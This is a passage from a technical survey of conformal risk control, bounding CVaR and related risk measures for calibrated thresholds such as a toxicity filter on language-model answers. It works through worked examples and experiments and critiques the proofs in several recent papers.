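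The classifier used in place of human raters agrees with the machine score more closely than real raters would. Both scores come from versions of one model, so they may share blind spots that human raters would notice. Rank correlation over all answers is also a crude measure of agreement here, because a machine score could order thousands of harmless answers correctly and still miss the few harmful ones.

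### What a stricter threshold costs

A developer who wants to answer every prompt can keep sampling until an answer passes the filter. If each answer to prompt *x* passes with probability $s(x)$, this takes $1/s(x)$ attempts on average. Chen and colleagues define the sampling cost as the average over prompts:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\hat\lambda)=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{s(x)}\right],\qquad s(x)=P\big(\text{machine score}<\hat\lambda\mid x\big).$$

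In the toxicity experiment, the L-statistic version required the least computation at every setting, because its tighter bound allowed a higher threshold. Computation also fell as the machine score agreed better with the "human" one, so a developer who resamples needs more of it when the machine score is poor.

A small group of difficult prompts can account for many of the answers generated. If 99% of prompts have a pass rate of 90% and the remaining 1% have a pass rate of 1%, the model generates an average of 2.1 answers per prompt, and almost half of all answers are for the difficult 1%.

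Such prompts also make it hard to estimate how many answers must be sampled, on average, before one passes. At a pass rate of 1%, there is a 67% chance that none of 40 sampled answers passes. The estimated pass rate is then 0 and the estimated number of samples needed is infinite. Chen and colleagues estimate the pass rate by Monte Carlo (repeated random sampling) but do not explain how they handle this case.

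### Resampling until an answer passes

During calibration, if no candidate passes for one of those difficult prompts, the system abstains and the loss is zero. If the deployed system keeps sampling instead, it will eventually answer the prompt, and the answer can have a high loss that calibration did not account for.

Suppose 95% of prompts are harmless and always have a loss of 0. On the other 5%, each answer has a 1% chance of passing the filter, and every answer that passes has a human score of 0.8. With 40 candidates per prompt, only 33% of the difficult prompts have a passing candidate. About 1.7% of all prompts therefore have a loss of 0.8 during calibration, and the CVaR at 0.9 is

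$$\frac{0.0165\times0.8}{0.1}\approx0.13.$$

With unlimited resampling, every difficult prompt gets an answer with a score of 0.8, and the CVaR is 0.05 × 0.8/0.1 = 0.40. A filter calibrated to a target of 0.15 could have a true CVaR of 0.40, and no amount of calibration data would reveal the gap.

Chen and colleagues justify resampling by the rule that any answer from the kept set is safe to show. That rule does not apply here, because an answer found on the 41st attempt was not in the 40-answer candidate set. The resulting error may be smaller in practice, or absent. On prompts where most answers pass, calibration uses the worst loss among many answers, while the user sees only one answer. This can offset the missing losses on difficult prompts, but whether it does depends on the prompts, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

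The candidate set raises a similar problem. In the toxicity experiment, calibration excluded answers with perplexity above 2.61, the median over all generated answers, which removed about half of them. The resampling rule checks only the machine score, so it can return these excluded answers. They are not necessarily toxic, but the calibrated loss did not include raters' scores for them.

The simplest fix is to deploy the calibrated procedure. The system generates candidates as it did during calibration, up to the same limit, returns the first one that passes all the filters, and abstains if none does. It can stop early because the remaining candidates would not change the answer. In the example above, a limit of 40 would reduce the average number of attempts on a difficult prompt from 100 to 33, and the system would abstain on 67% of these prompts.

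Counting an empty set as the maximum loss during calibration would not work as a substitute. The loss would be 1 at the lowest threshold, where every set is empty, so the upward search would fail at its first step. The loss could also fall as λ rose. A developer who cannot accept abstention could return a fixed reply that people have already rated harmless, which has the same zero loss as returning nothing.

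## A CVaR guarantee that holds on average over calibration samples

The bounds on CVaR described so far all come with a confidence level. A developer who would accept an average guarantee could use a smaller margin, but the standard proof breaks down for CVaR, because averaging the CVaRs of several collections of losses does not give the CVaR of their mixture. Yeh and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the loss. They replace each loss with a transformed loss whose mean is never below the CVaR of the original, then apply the ordinary rule for average loss. (Another method, based on the random gaps between ordered losses, also gives an average guarantee.)

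### Turning CVaR into an ordinary mean

The transformed loss comes from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula of the previous section, where CVaR is the minimum over a cut-off *t* of

$$g(t)=t+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(L-t,0)\big].$$

To see why this works, write the expected excess over *t* as an average over the quantiles of the loss:

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(L-t,0)\big]=\int_0^1\max\big(F^{-1}(p)-t,\,0\big)\,dp\ \ge\ \int_\beta^1\big(F^{-1}(p)-t\big)\,dp.$$

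The inequality holds because leaving out the quantiles at levels below β removes only nonnegative terms, and max(*x*, 0) is never less than *x*. Dividing by 1 − β and adding *t* gives $g(t)\ge\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta$ for every *t*. The two are equal when *t* is the VaR, because the quantiles at levels above β are then at least *t* and the others are at most *t*.

*Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) used the formula to choose investment portfolios with a low CVaR, and the same calculation gave the VaR. A method for adjusting the threshold during deployment is also based on the formula. Calibration needs only the inequality, which holds even for a badly chosen *t*.

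The user fixes *t* in advance and replaces each calibration loss with

$$\tilde L_i(\lambda)=t+\frac{\max\{L_i(\lambda)-t,\,0\}}{1-\beta}.$$

With β = 0.9 and *t* = 0.1, every loss up to 0.1 becomes 0.1, and a loss of 0.5 becomes 0.1 + 0.4/0.1 = 4.1. If the original loss rises with λ, the transformed loss cannot fall. Its largest possible value is $\tilde B=t+(B-t)/(1-\beta)$, so the rule for average loss becomes

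$$\hat\lambda=\sup\left\{\lambda:\ \frac{\tilde L_1(\lambda)+\dots+\tilde L_n(\lambda)+\tilde B}{n+1}\le\alpha\right\}.$$

The expected transformed loss of the new case is at most α, by the proof in the first section. The CVaR of its original loss is no higher, so it is also at most α. This holds at every sample size and requires only exchangeability.

In the running example with *t* = 0, the transformation multiplies every loss by ten. The transformed losses add up to 210, the imaginary case adds 10, and the bound is 220/1,001, or about 0.220. With *t* = 0.1, only the 50 losses above 0.1 have an excess. The excesses add up to 30 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.4 = 11, and the imaginary case has an excess of 0.9, so the bound is

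$$0.1+\frac{10\times(11+0.9)}{1{,}001}\approx0.219.$$

Both are close to the sample CVaR of 0.21. The L-statistic bound was 0.25 and the Berk–Jones bound was 0.32, but those bounds are guarantees about a single calibration sample.

Choosing *t* = 0 is the same as controlling the mean loss with a target of (1 − β)α. A developer who wants a CVaR of at most 0.22 at β = 0.9 can get that guarantee by calibrating the mean loss to 0.022 with the original method. This works well when at most a fraction 1 − β of the losses are above zero.

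The two collections from the first section, one with 15% of its losses at 0.2 and the other with 5% at 0.4, show how the transformed loss avoids the step that failed for CVaR. Each collection had a CVaR of 0.2, but their mixture had a CVaR of 0.25. With *t* = 0, their mean transformed losses are 0.3 and 0.2, which average to exactly 0.25. The mean transformed loss of a mixture is always the average of the collections' means, as long as *t* is the same for both.

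### Choosing the cut-off

Suppose the user picks the best *t* for each collection separately. The mean transformed loss is then 0.2 in both, with *t* = 0.2 in the first and *t* = 0 in the second. Both collections appear to meet a target of 0.2, although the CVaR of the mixture is 0.25. Therefore *t* must not depend on the calibration losses, and the user cannot try several values of *t* on the calibration set and keep the one that allows the highest threshold.

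With independent prompts and a large calibration set, breaking this rule should do little damage, since the best *t* would hardly vary between samples, but the proof would no longer apply. Yeh and colleagues recommend choosing the *t* that gives the highest threshold on a separate set of scored cases, such as the training set.

A poor choice of *t* makes the bound looser but never invalid. In the running example the bounds are:

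| Cut-off *t* | Bound on CVaR at β = 0.9 | Bound on CVaR at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.220 | 2.198 |
| 0.1 | 0.219 | 1.289 |
| 0.2 | 0.268 | 0.879 |
| 0.3 | 0.347 | 0.770 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.550 |
| 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.640 |

The cut-offs that work best at β = 0.9 give useless bounds above 1 at β = 0.99, where the sample VaR is 0.5.

Without the imaginary case, the slope of the bound in *t* is 1 − (share of losses above *t*)/(1 − β). Setting *t* too high by 0.1 therefore raises the bound by at most 0.1, while setting it too low by 0.1 can raise the bound by up to 0.9 at β = 0.9 and by up to 9.9 at β = 0.99. It is safer to err upwards, but *t* must stay below the target α, because the transformed losses are never less than *t* and no threshold can pass if *t* is above α.

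The best *t* is the VaR of the filtered system at its final threshold. A developer who used the unfiltered model's VaR instead could easily get a *t* above α and a filter that blocks everything.

Even with a perfect *t*, the imaginary case's contribution to the bound is up to 1/(1 − β) times as large as it is for the mean. With 1,000 prompts and *t* = 0, it adds about 0.01 at β = 0.9 and 0.1 at β = 0.99. Yeh and colleagues leave the tightness of their method to future work, but the lower bound that Angelopoulos and colleagues proved for average loss gives a partial answer. Under its conditions, and unless the filter already passes everything, the expected transformed loss is at least $\alpha-2\tilde B/(n+1)$. For *t* = 0, β = 0.9 and 1,000 prompts, this is α − 0.02. Any further slack comes from the choice of *t*.

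### What the average covers

Yeh and colleagues contrast their "certain" bound with earlier high-probability bounds, but it is certain only in the sense that the user does not choose a δ. It limits the CVaR of the new loss over random draws of both the calibration sample and the new prompt.

Suppose 1,000 companies each rate their own sample of prompts from the same population, calibrate their own filter and then answer one new prompt. The guarantee covers the pooled losses, so the average of the 100 worst should be at most α in expectation. Some of the companies' filters will still have a CVaR above α.

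The guarantee also limits the average of the filters' own CVaRs. Let $R(\hat\lambda)$ be the true CVaR of the threshold chosen from one calibration sample. For that sample, $R(\hat\lambda)$ is at most the expected transformed loss of a new prompt, because the inequality for *g* holds for any loss distribution. Averaging over calibration samples gives

$$\mathbb E\big[R(\hat\lambda)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[\tilde L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big]\ \le\ \alpha.$$

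Shapiro and Li (2026) give the general reason in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*. For a fixed *t*, *g*(*t*) is linear in the loss distribution, and a minimum of linear functions is concave, so the CVaR of a mixture is at least the average of the CVaRs of its parts. Limiting the CVaR of the pooled losses is therefore stricter than limiting the average CVaR.

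VaR does not have this property. Suppose half of all calibration samples lead to a filter with 12% of losses at 0.5, and the other half to a filter with 2% at 0.5, with all other losses zero. At β = 0.9, the filters' VaRs are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. Only 7% of the pooled losses are at 0.5, so the pooled VaR is 0. A guarantee on the pooled VaR can therefore hold at a target of 0 even though half of the filters have a VaR of 0.5. The filters' CVaRs are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3, below the pooled CVaR of 0.35.

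Still, the average CVaR can meet the target even when the one filter a developer deploys does not. In the running example, the standard error of the CVaR estimate is about 0.025, and the average guarantee leaves a margin of only 0.01 above the sample CVaR. If the errors were roughly normal, about 35% of calibration samples would lead to a threshold whose true CVaR is above the target.

The excess would usually be small, but, as with the mean, the guarantee puts no useful limit on it. A developer who calibrates once and then serves millions of users would be better off with a high-probability bound. The average guarantee makes more sense for a developer who recalibrates often on fresh samples and cares about overall performance across those calibrations.

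### Other risk measures

The same argument works for any risk measure of the form

$$R[L]=\inf_t\big\{t+\mathbb E[\phi(L-t)]\big\},$$

where φ is convex and never decreases, φ(0) = 0 and φ(*x*) ≥ *x* everywhere (there is also a technical continuity condition). These measures are the optimized certainty equivalents. Ben‐Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old‐New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, trace the idea to their own work of 1986. The function φ sets how heavily losses above *t* count. Choosing φ(*x*) = *x* gives the mean, and φ(*x*) = max(*x*, 0)/(1 − β) gives CVaR.

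The user replaces each loss with *t* + φ(*L* − *t*) and proceeds as before. The new loss still rises with λ because φ never decreases. Its mean is at least the risk because the risk is the minimum of that mean over *t*. Yeh and colleagues call this procedure conformal OCE risk control, or CORC.

One example is the entropic risk, $\frac1\gamma\ln\mathbb E[e^{\gamma L}]$, which gives large losses exponentially more weight and has no sharp tail cut-off. It corresponds to $\phi(x)=(e^{\gamma x}-1)/\gamma$. With γ = 5, its value in the running example is 0.054, and the method gives a bound of 0.077 for *t* = 0.05. Much of the gap comes from the imaginary case, because a loss of 1 has a weight of $e^5$, or about 148.

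This answers the open question only in part, because most quantile-based measures are not optimized certainty equivalents. Yeh and colleagues leave distortion risk measures to future work, but the argument seems to extend easily to those whose weights never decrease towards the tail. Shapiro and Li note that such measures are weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail levels, so the user could fix a cut-off for each level and average the transformed losses with the same weights. This would still not cover the VaR interval from 0.9 to 0.99, which gives no weight to the worst 1%.

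For CVaR, Yeh and colleagues also relax the condition that every loss rises with λ. Some losses may fall instead, provided each moves in only one direction and *t* is at least the highest possible loss at the lowest λ. A falling loss then starts at or below *t* and stays there, so its excess is always zero and its transformed value never changes.

This could help with a filter that returns a fixed reply instead of abstaining. Suppose there is one answer per prompt and the fixed reply is slightly unhelpful, with a loss of up to 0.05. Letting an answer through lowers the loss on that prompt if the answer is good and raises it if the answer is bad. The CVaR guarantee still holds if *t* is at least 0.05. The guarantee would not cover a loss that rises and then falls on the same prompt. For such losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest using, at each λ, the highest loss at any setting at least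 as strict. This restores the guarantee but is wasteful if the loss moves up and down a lot.

### The battery experiment

Yeh and colleagues tested CVaR control on a battery that buys and sells electricity. A neural network predicts the next day's hourly prices, and a program plans the charging and discharging. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, scales the whole plan. The loss is the money spent on electricity minus the money earned, so it is negative on a profitable day. On such days a higher λ lowers the loss, so the experiment needs the relaxed condition.

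The data covered 2,189 days from 2011 to 2016. Each of ten random splits held out 20% of the days for testing and used about 613 for calibration. The benefit is the profit minus penalties for rapid charging and for keeping the battery far from half full. With *t* tuned on the training days, the averages on the test days were as follows:

| Target α | CVaR at β = 0.9 | CVaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.99 | Benefit at β = 0.9 | Benefit at 0.95 | Benefit at 0.99 |
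|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 21.3 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 35.6 | 21.5 | 9.0 |

The average CVaR was between 65% and 81% of the target. At β = 0.99, the tail of each test set contains only four or five days, so those figures are rough.

The tuned *t* was zero or nearly zero at β = 0.9 and 0.95, so the method was in effect controlling an ordinary mean, with gains counted as zero. The rule then depends on the target α and the tail level β only through (1 − β)α. This product is 0.5 both for a target of 5 at β = 0.9 and for a target of 10 at β = 0.95, and the benefits were almost the same (21.3 and 21.5).

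Zero was also the lowest *t* that the relaxed condition allowed. A tuned value of zero at β = 0.95 suggests that the battery lost money on at most about 5% of the training days. The worst 10% would then include some profitable days, which lower the true CVaR but not the bound. This explains part of the gap between the measured CVaR and the target.

The imaginary day explains another part, especially at β = 0.99. Yeh and colleagues set the maximum loss at 100λ. With 613 calibration days and a target of 2, the imaginary day limits λ to about 0.12 regardless of the data. They also report that larger calibration sets brought the CVaR closer to the target, with diminishing returns.

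They chose 100 as the maximum loss because no loss in their training and validation data exceeded it, but the theorem requires a maximum that holds for every possible day. They had also added normally distributed noise to the prices, so strictly speaking no such maximum exists. The noise was small, and the greater practical risk is a price spike larger than any in the data. A toxicity score between 0 and 1 does not have this problem because its maximum is fixed in advance.

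The researchers conclude that the results are not very sensitive to *t*, but one of their two tests could hardly have shown otherwise, because it changed *t* by up to 50% in either direction, which leaves a *t* of zero unchanged. The other test added fixed amounts to *t*. With a target of 2 at β = 0.9, raising *t* from 0 to 1 lowered the benefit from 8.6 to 6.8, and raising it to 2 lowered the benefit to 0.7, because *t* had reached the target. With a target of 10, the same increase of 2 lowered the benefit only from 35.6 to 34.8.

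### Training the model together with the threshold

The paper's second idea, conformal risk training, adjusts the model to perform better after calibration. Training splits each batch in two, using one half as a small calibration set to determine λ and the other to measure the model's performance at that λ. The training step then accounts for both the parameters' direct effect on performance and their effect through λ. After training, the user recalibrates on fresh data, so the guarantee does not depend on whether the training worked.

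In the battery experiment, this raised the average benefit by 7.2% to 22.6% over calibration alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same objective, followed by calibration, gave no improvement.

The tumour experiment used the gut-polyp task from the first section, with 400 images for calibration and 338 for testing in each of ten splits. It controlled the mean share of tumour pixels missed, not the CVaR, so it is evidence only for the training method.

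| Target for tumour pixels missed | Missed, calibration only | Missed, with risk training | False positives, calibration only | False positives, with risk training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 84% | 47% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 52% | 39% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.6% | 26% | 15% |

The two averages above 10% are within the variation between splits, which had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. At the 1% target, the guarantee held, but the output was nearly useless because calibration alone made the model mark 84% of healthy pixels as tumour. Even the specially trained model marked almost half of the healthy pixels.

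None of these experiments used a language model, although Yeh and colleagues name language-model alignment as a possible application. For the toxicity filter, the calibration step would work with a black-box language model, but the training step would not, because it needs gradients. A developer who owns the machine scorer could in principle train the scorer instead and leave the language model's answers fixed, since the threshold acts on the scores.

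## Tighter bounds from random gaps between ordered losses

None of the high-probability bounds on CVaR described so far is both tight and valid at every sample size. In the running example at β = 0.9, the Berk–Jones band gives 0.32 and holds at every sample size, while the L-statistic bound of 0.25 holds only in the limit. Shi and colleagues designed occupancy-based quantile risk control (OQRC), published in September 2026, to have both properties. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) had already used the same idea for the mean loss, and *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (CVPR 2026) extends it to CVaR.

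The idea gives valid bounds for VaR and for the mean. For CVaR, the published proofs are incomplete, and a small counterexample below shows that the bound can fail more often than it should. Applying the idea slightly differently gives a proven bound on CVaR that is almost as tight in the running example.

### Simulating the unknown probabilities

The sorted calibration losses divide the range from 0 to the maximum loss *B* into *n* + 1 bins. A new loss falls between $L_{(i-1)}$ and $L_{(i)}$ with probability $F(L_{(i)})-F(L_{(i-1)})$. These probabilities are unknown because *F* is, but their distribution over repeated calibration samples is known. If *F* is continuous, the values $F(L_{(i)})$ are distributed like *n* sorted uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, a fact the Berk–Jones band also relies on. The bin probabilities are therefore distributed like the *n* + 1 gaps that these numbers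 leave between 0 and 1. The gaps follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, which means that every way of dividing a total of 1 among them is equally likely.

The method simulates these gaps:

1. Draw *n* uniform random numbers, sort them and record the *n* + 1 gaps.
2. Use the gaps as bin probabilities, and treat every loss in a bin as if it were at the bin's upper edge. The top bin has upper edge *B*.
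3. Compute the CVaR of the resulting distribution.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 1 − δ quantile of the results.

In the running example, this gives a bound of about 0.25 at β = 0.9, close to the L-statistic bound. At β = 0.99, where the L-statistic bound dropped to 0.50, the simulated bound is higher, at 0.65, because the top bin always adds some losses of 1.

The Berk–Jones band has to allow for an unlucky value at every rank at once. The simulation computes only the CVaR, so a lucky gap in one place can offset an unlucky one elsewhere.

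### OQRC: counting test cases in the bins

Shi and colleagues' guarantee is for the CVaR of the next *m* cases rather than of the whole population, so they work with the number of test cases in each bin. If the *n* + *m* losses are independent draws from one population, with no ties, every ordering of them is equally likely, so every possible set of counts has the same probability, $m!\,n!/(m+n)!$.

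Suppose the calibration losses are 0.2 and 0.5, the maximum is 1 and there are two test cases. The two test losses can fall into the three bins in six ways, each with probability 1/6:

| Test losses in 0–0.2 | In 0.2–0.5 | In 0.5–1 | Limit on the worst test loss | Limit on the average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
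| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

The limit on the worst test loss is 1 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.2 with probability 1/6. The bound is therefore 0.5 at 50% confidence and 1 at any higher confidence. This is correct because the worst test loss is below the larger calibration loss exactly when the largest of the four losses is a calibration loss, which happens half the time.

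With 200 calibration cases and 500 test cases there are about $10^{180}$ arrangements, so the method samples them. For each sample, it randomly picks 200 of the 700 positions in a sorted list for the calibration cases and counts the test cases between them. As the number of test cases *m* grows, the shares of test cases in the bins approach the random gaps described above. The formula for this limit in the paper's appendix uses each bin's lower edge, apparently by mistake, and gives a bound that is too low.

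Unlike the L-statistic bound, this bound cannot fall when losses rise, as long as the user applies the same random draws at every threshold. Shi and colleagues' algorithm makes new draws at each threshold, starts from the riskiest threshold and accepts the first one that passes. A threshold could then pass by chance because of simulation noise, so it is safer to reuse the draws, as *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* does, or to start from the safest threshold and move towards riskier ones.

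### Results with 200 calibration cases

The L-statistic method fell short of its stated confidence in the main experiments, which used a CVaR target of 0.4 at β = 0.8 and required 90% confidence.

| Task | Trials within target, OQRC | Average distance from target, OQRC | Average distance, truncated Berk–Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps in medical images | 93.5% | 0.120 | 0.324 |
| Objects in photos | 95.9% | 0.082 | 0.325 |
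| Emotions in comments | 92.5% | 0.139 | 0.336 |

The Berk–Jones bound stayed within the target in every trial, but it was far too cautious. On the photos, its average CVaR was about 0.075 when 0.4 was allowed. OQRC could use less cautious settings, so it returned 3.3 labels per photo instead of 6.8, and 5.4 per comment instead of 11.1. For the VaR interval from 0.85 to 0.95 on the photos, OQRC cut the average distance from the target by 79%.

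The comparison slightly favours OQRC, because the other bounds apply to the population and do not account for sampling noise in the 500 test cases. However, this noise is much too small to explain the difference between OQRC and Berk–Jones.

OQRC met its target in more than 90% of trials, although Shi and colleagues' theory predicts a rate close to 90% for large calibration sets. They explain that the theory assumes a continuous loss with a density bounded away from zero, while the loss in these trials, the share of missed labels, takes only a few values. On synthetic data with a continuous loss, the rate approached the required confidence as the calibration set grew.

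### The Bayesian version

Snell and Griffiths arrive at the random gaps through Bayesian quadrature, which estimates the area under a curve known at only a few points. It starts with a prior distribution over possible curves and updates it with the measured heights to get a posterior distribution for the area. Here the curve is the quantile function $F^{-1}(p)$, and the area under it from *p* = 0 to 1 is the mean loss. The calibration losses are the heights, but the points where they were measured, $F(L_{(i)})$, are unknown. Snell and Griffiths give these points the distribution of sorted uniform random numbers.

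To avoid having to choose a prior, they take the highest curve that fits the measured heights, which again means using the upper edge of each bin. The area under this curve is

$$L^+=\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\,L_{(i)}+D_{n+1}B,$$

where $D_1,\dots,D_{n+1}$ are the random gaps. Each gap has mean 1/(*n* + 1), so the mean of $L^+$ is the sum of the losses plus *B*, divided by *n* + 1. This is the quantity that the original conformal risk control rule compares with α. The original rule thus uses only the mean of $L^+$, and Snell and Griffiths propose using an upper quantile instead.

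The theorem states that, given the observed losses and any prior, the posterior probability that the true mean is at most *b* is at least the probability that $L^+\le b$. This cannot hold for every prior. Someone who is certain that the losses follow one particular distribution will keep believing in that distribution's mean, however low the calibration losses are. The theorem implicitly assumes that the sizes of the observed losses give no information about their ranks in the population. The Dirichlet distribution describes the gaps before the losses are observed, but the theorem applies it afterwards.

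*Spectral Conformal Risk Control* extends the method to spectral risk measures, the distortion risk measures, such as CVaR, whose weights never decrease towards the tail. The paper replaces each gap with the total weight the risk measure gives it. To guard against simulation error, it draws 5,000 sets of gaps and uses a Clopper–Pearson bound to check that at least 95% of all possible draws would meet the target. With 256 thresholds and a permitted simulation error of 0.1%, about 96% of the 5,000 draws must meet the target.

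The paper's supplement distinguishes an ideal version of this sampling from the implemented one. In the ideal version, the cut points are the true ranks $F(L_{(i)})$, which "remain dependent on the calibration sample", while the implemented version uses fresh random numbers that are independent of the data. Drawing more samples does not reduce this difference, although the supplement describes it as only a matter of numerical approximation. Once the calibration sample is fixed, its true ranks are fixed too, so the ideal version has a single unknown value and nothing to simulate.

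The difference matters because the proof relies on the simulated risk never being lower than the true risk. This is correct for the true ranks. If it also held for fresh random numbers, a single draw of at most α would guarantee that the true risk is at most α, and the user could replace the 95% quantile of the draws with the 1% quantile. In the running example, the 1% quantile is about 0.16, so this argument would certify 0.16 as a limit on CVaR although the sample CVaR is 0.21.

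### Why the argument works for VaR but not for CVaR

The method ranks all possible draws from best to worst and assumes that the true draw is equally likely to have any rank. This is correct for VaR, because each draw picks out one of the calibration losses (or *B*), and a later position in the sorted list gives at least as high a value whatever the losses are. The 95% quantile is therefore at a fixed position in the list. In the running example it is the 916th smallest loss, which is the same as the binomial bound from the section on VaR.

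For CVaR, the ranking of the draws depends on the calibration losses. The simplest example of this problem is the average test loss, which is CVaR at β = 0 and whose limits are in the table above. With calibration losses of 0.2 and 0.5, the arrangement with both test losses in the middle bin has the third-lowest limit, 0.50. If the calibration losses were 0.2 and 0.7, its limit would be 0.70, and it would rank fourth, after the arrangement with one test loss in each outer bin.

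Shi and colleagues prove that all arrangements are equally likely before the calibration losses are known, and infer that the true arrangement is equally likely to have any rank. But the calibration losses affect both the ranking and the probabilities of the arrangements. When the two calibration losses are far apart, two test losses in the middle bin rank as a bad outcome, and this is also when that outcome is most likely. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true arrangement is among the lowest three in 19/48 of cases (about 40%), instead of the 50% that the proof requires.

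The bound still holds in this example. The average test loss stays within the 50% bound in 62.5% of cases, because rounding every test loss up to the edge of its bin leaves some slack. This step of the proof is wrong, but the result could still be true if the rounding always made up for the error.

### A case where the CVaR bound fails

The rounding is not always enough. Suppose 20% of losses in the population are 0, 50% are 0.9 and 30% are 1. At β = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the worst 80%, which is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1)/0.8 = 0.9375. With two calibration losses and a required confidence of 50%, the random-gap bound is the median of the simulated CVaRs:

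| Calibration losses | Probability | Bound on CVaR | At least 0.9375? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss of 1 | 49% | at most 0.9366 | No |
| 0 and 1 | 12% | 0.884 | No |
| 0.9 and 1 | 30% | 0.988 | Yes |
| 1 and 1 | 9% | 1 | Yes |

The bound fails in 61% of samples, although it should fail in at most 50%. In the sample with losses of 0 and 1, the last two of the three bins both have an upper edge of 1. The simulated share of losses at 1 is therefore the sum of their random gaps, which has a median of 0.707. Dividing by 0.8 gives the bound of 0.884.

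OQRC fails in the same way, because as the number of test cases grows, its bound approaches the random-gap bound and the CVaR of the test set approaches that of the population. OQRC's finite-sample theorem is therefore false for CVaR in general.

The problem in this small example persists with larger calibration sets. Suppose 90% of losses are 0, 8% are 0.9 and 2% are 1, with β = 0.9. CVaR now depends on two unknown shares, the share of losses above 0 and the share equal to 1. A sample with too few of either can make the bound too low. As the sample grows, the failure rate of the nominal 95% bound approaches about 14%. This limit can approach 20% if losses of 1 make up a much smaller part of the tail.

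This happens when the loss distribution has a gap exactly at the VaR, as it does here between 0 and 0.9. If the density is positive around the VaR, the failure rate approaches 5% as the sample grows. For a population that matches the running example, where the gap runs only from 0 to 0.1, the large-sample rate is about 7%. A filter that abstains on a fraction of prompts close to β can easily produce such a gap, and so can human ratings on a short scale.

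The experiments provide little evidence about this problem. Shi and colleagues found no shortfall in their three tasks, but three tasks at one tail level cannot establish a guarantee for every distribution. The synthetic test in *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* used only losses of 0 or 1. In that case, CVaR depends only on the unknown share of losses equal to 1, the ranking of the draws is the same for every sample, and the bound is valid.

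### The version with an average guarantee

Shi and colleagues also offer a rule without a confidence level. It averages the simulated CVaRs instead of taking a quantile, and accepts a threshold if the average is at most α. In their experiments, the average CVaR on test data stayed below the target in all nine combinations of task and target:

| CVaR target | Polyps | Photos | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
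| 0.4 | 0.379 | 0.385 | 0.387 |
| 0.2 | 0.181 | 0.178 | 0.186 |
| 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.088 |

The proof has the same gap as before. It shows that the average test CVaR is at most the average limit when the counts are those of the real test cases, but the algorithm uses counts drawn independently of the calibration losses. Suppose 90% of losses are 0 and 10% are 1, so that CVaR at 0.9 is 1. With 1,000 calibration cases, the computed limit averages about 0.95, because a draw with too few losses of 1 lowers it while a draw with too many cannot raise it above 1.

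The example concerns one fixed threshold, so it does not show that a calibrated filter would miss its target. For losses of 0 and 1, a search over finely spaced thresholds does keep the average CVaR within the target. Whether it also does so for other losses is an open question.

The calibration step in the method of Yeh and colleagues works without model training, and its guarantee is proven for CVaR. Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe that method as based on training and present their own rule as the first of its kind that needs none. In the running example, the method of Yeh and colleagues gave a bound of 0.219 with a good cut-off, while averaging the simulated CVaRs gives about 0.216. The difference is so small that there is little reason to accept the newer rule's weaker proof for CVaR. The newer rule is more useful for the VaR interval, which the method of Yeh and colleagues does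 not cover.

### Gaffke's bound for the mean

For the mean loss, the random-gap bound is older than any of these papers. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Norbert Gaffke proposed an equivalent test in 2005 and conjectured that it was valid. Learned-Miller and Thomas studied the corresponding bound for losses between 0 and 1 in 2020, still without a general proof. Vlassis and Thomas proved the conjecture in 2026. The argument from equally likely ranks would have proved it in a few lines if that argument were sound.

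The upper bound is the 1 − δ quantile of $L^+$, which Snell and Griffiths also compute. Their bound therefore has a high-probability guarantee over calibration samples at every sample size, although they derived it as a posterior probability. In the running example, it limits the mean loss to about 0.027 with 95% confidence. The tighter form of Hoeffding's bound gave 0.034, and the normal approximation, which has no finite-sample guarantee, gave 0.025.

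Phan and colleagues noted in 2021 that Gaffke's bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound when every loss is 0 or 1. For other losses, Ming and colleagues prove that the two-sided interval becomes as narrow as the usual normal one in large samples. It was the narrowest interval in their simulations, which included the Waudby-Smith and Ramdas interval that Bates and colleagues recommend for calibrating thresholds. With 1,000 cases and a true rate of 10%, its average width was 0.038, compared with about 0.070 for a recent method that also matches the normal interval in very large samples.

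Ming and colleagues show that Gaffke's bound is not the best possible, because another valid procedure never gives a wider interval and sometimes gives a narrower one. With more than two cases, however, their improvement changes the underlying test only for exceptional data, so it does not yet give a generally useful tighter bound. Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) prove in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* that no valid lower bound on the mean of nonnegative data can be tighter than Gaffke's if it ranks samples in the same order. Any improvement to that bound therefore has to rank some samples differently.

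The theorem requires independent losses, so exchangeability alone is not enough. The losses do not need a continuous distribution, so the bound is suitable for human ratings. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) recommends the bound for data that take only a few known values, such as ratings from 1 to 5, and provides Python and R packages that compute it.

### A proven bound on CVaR

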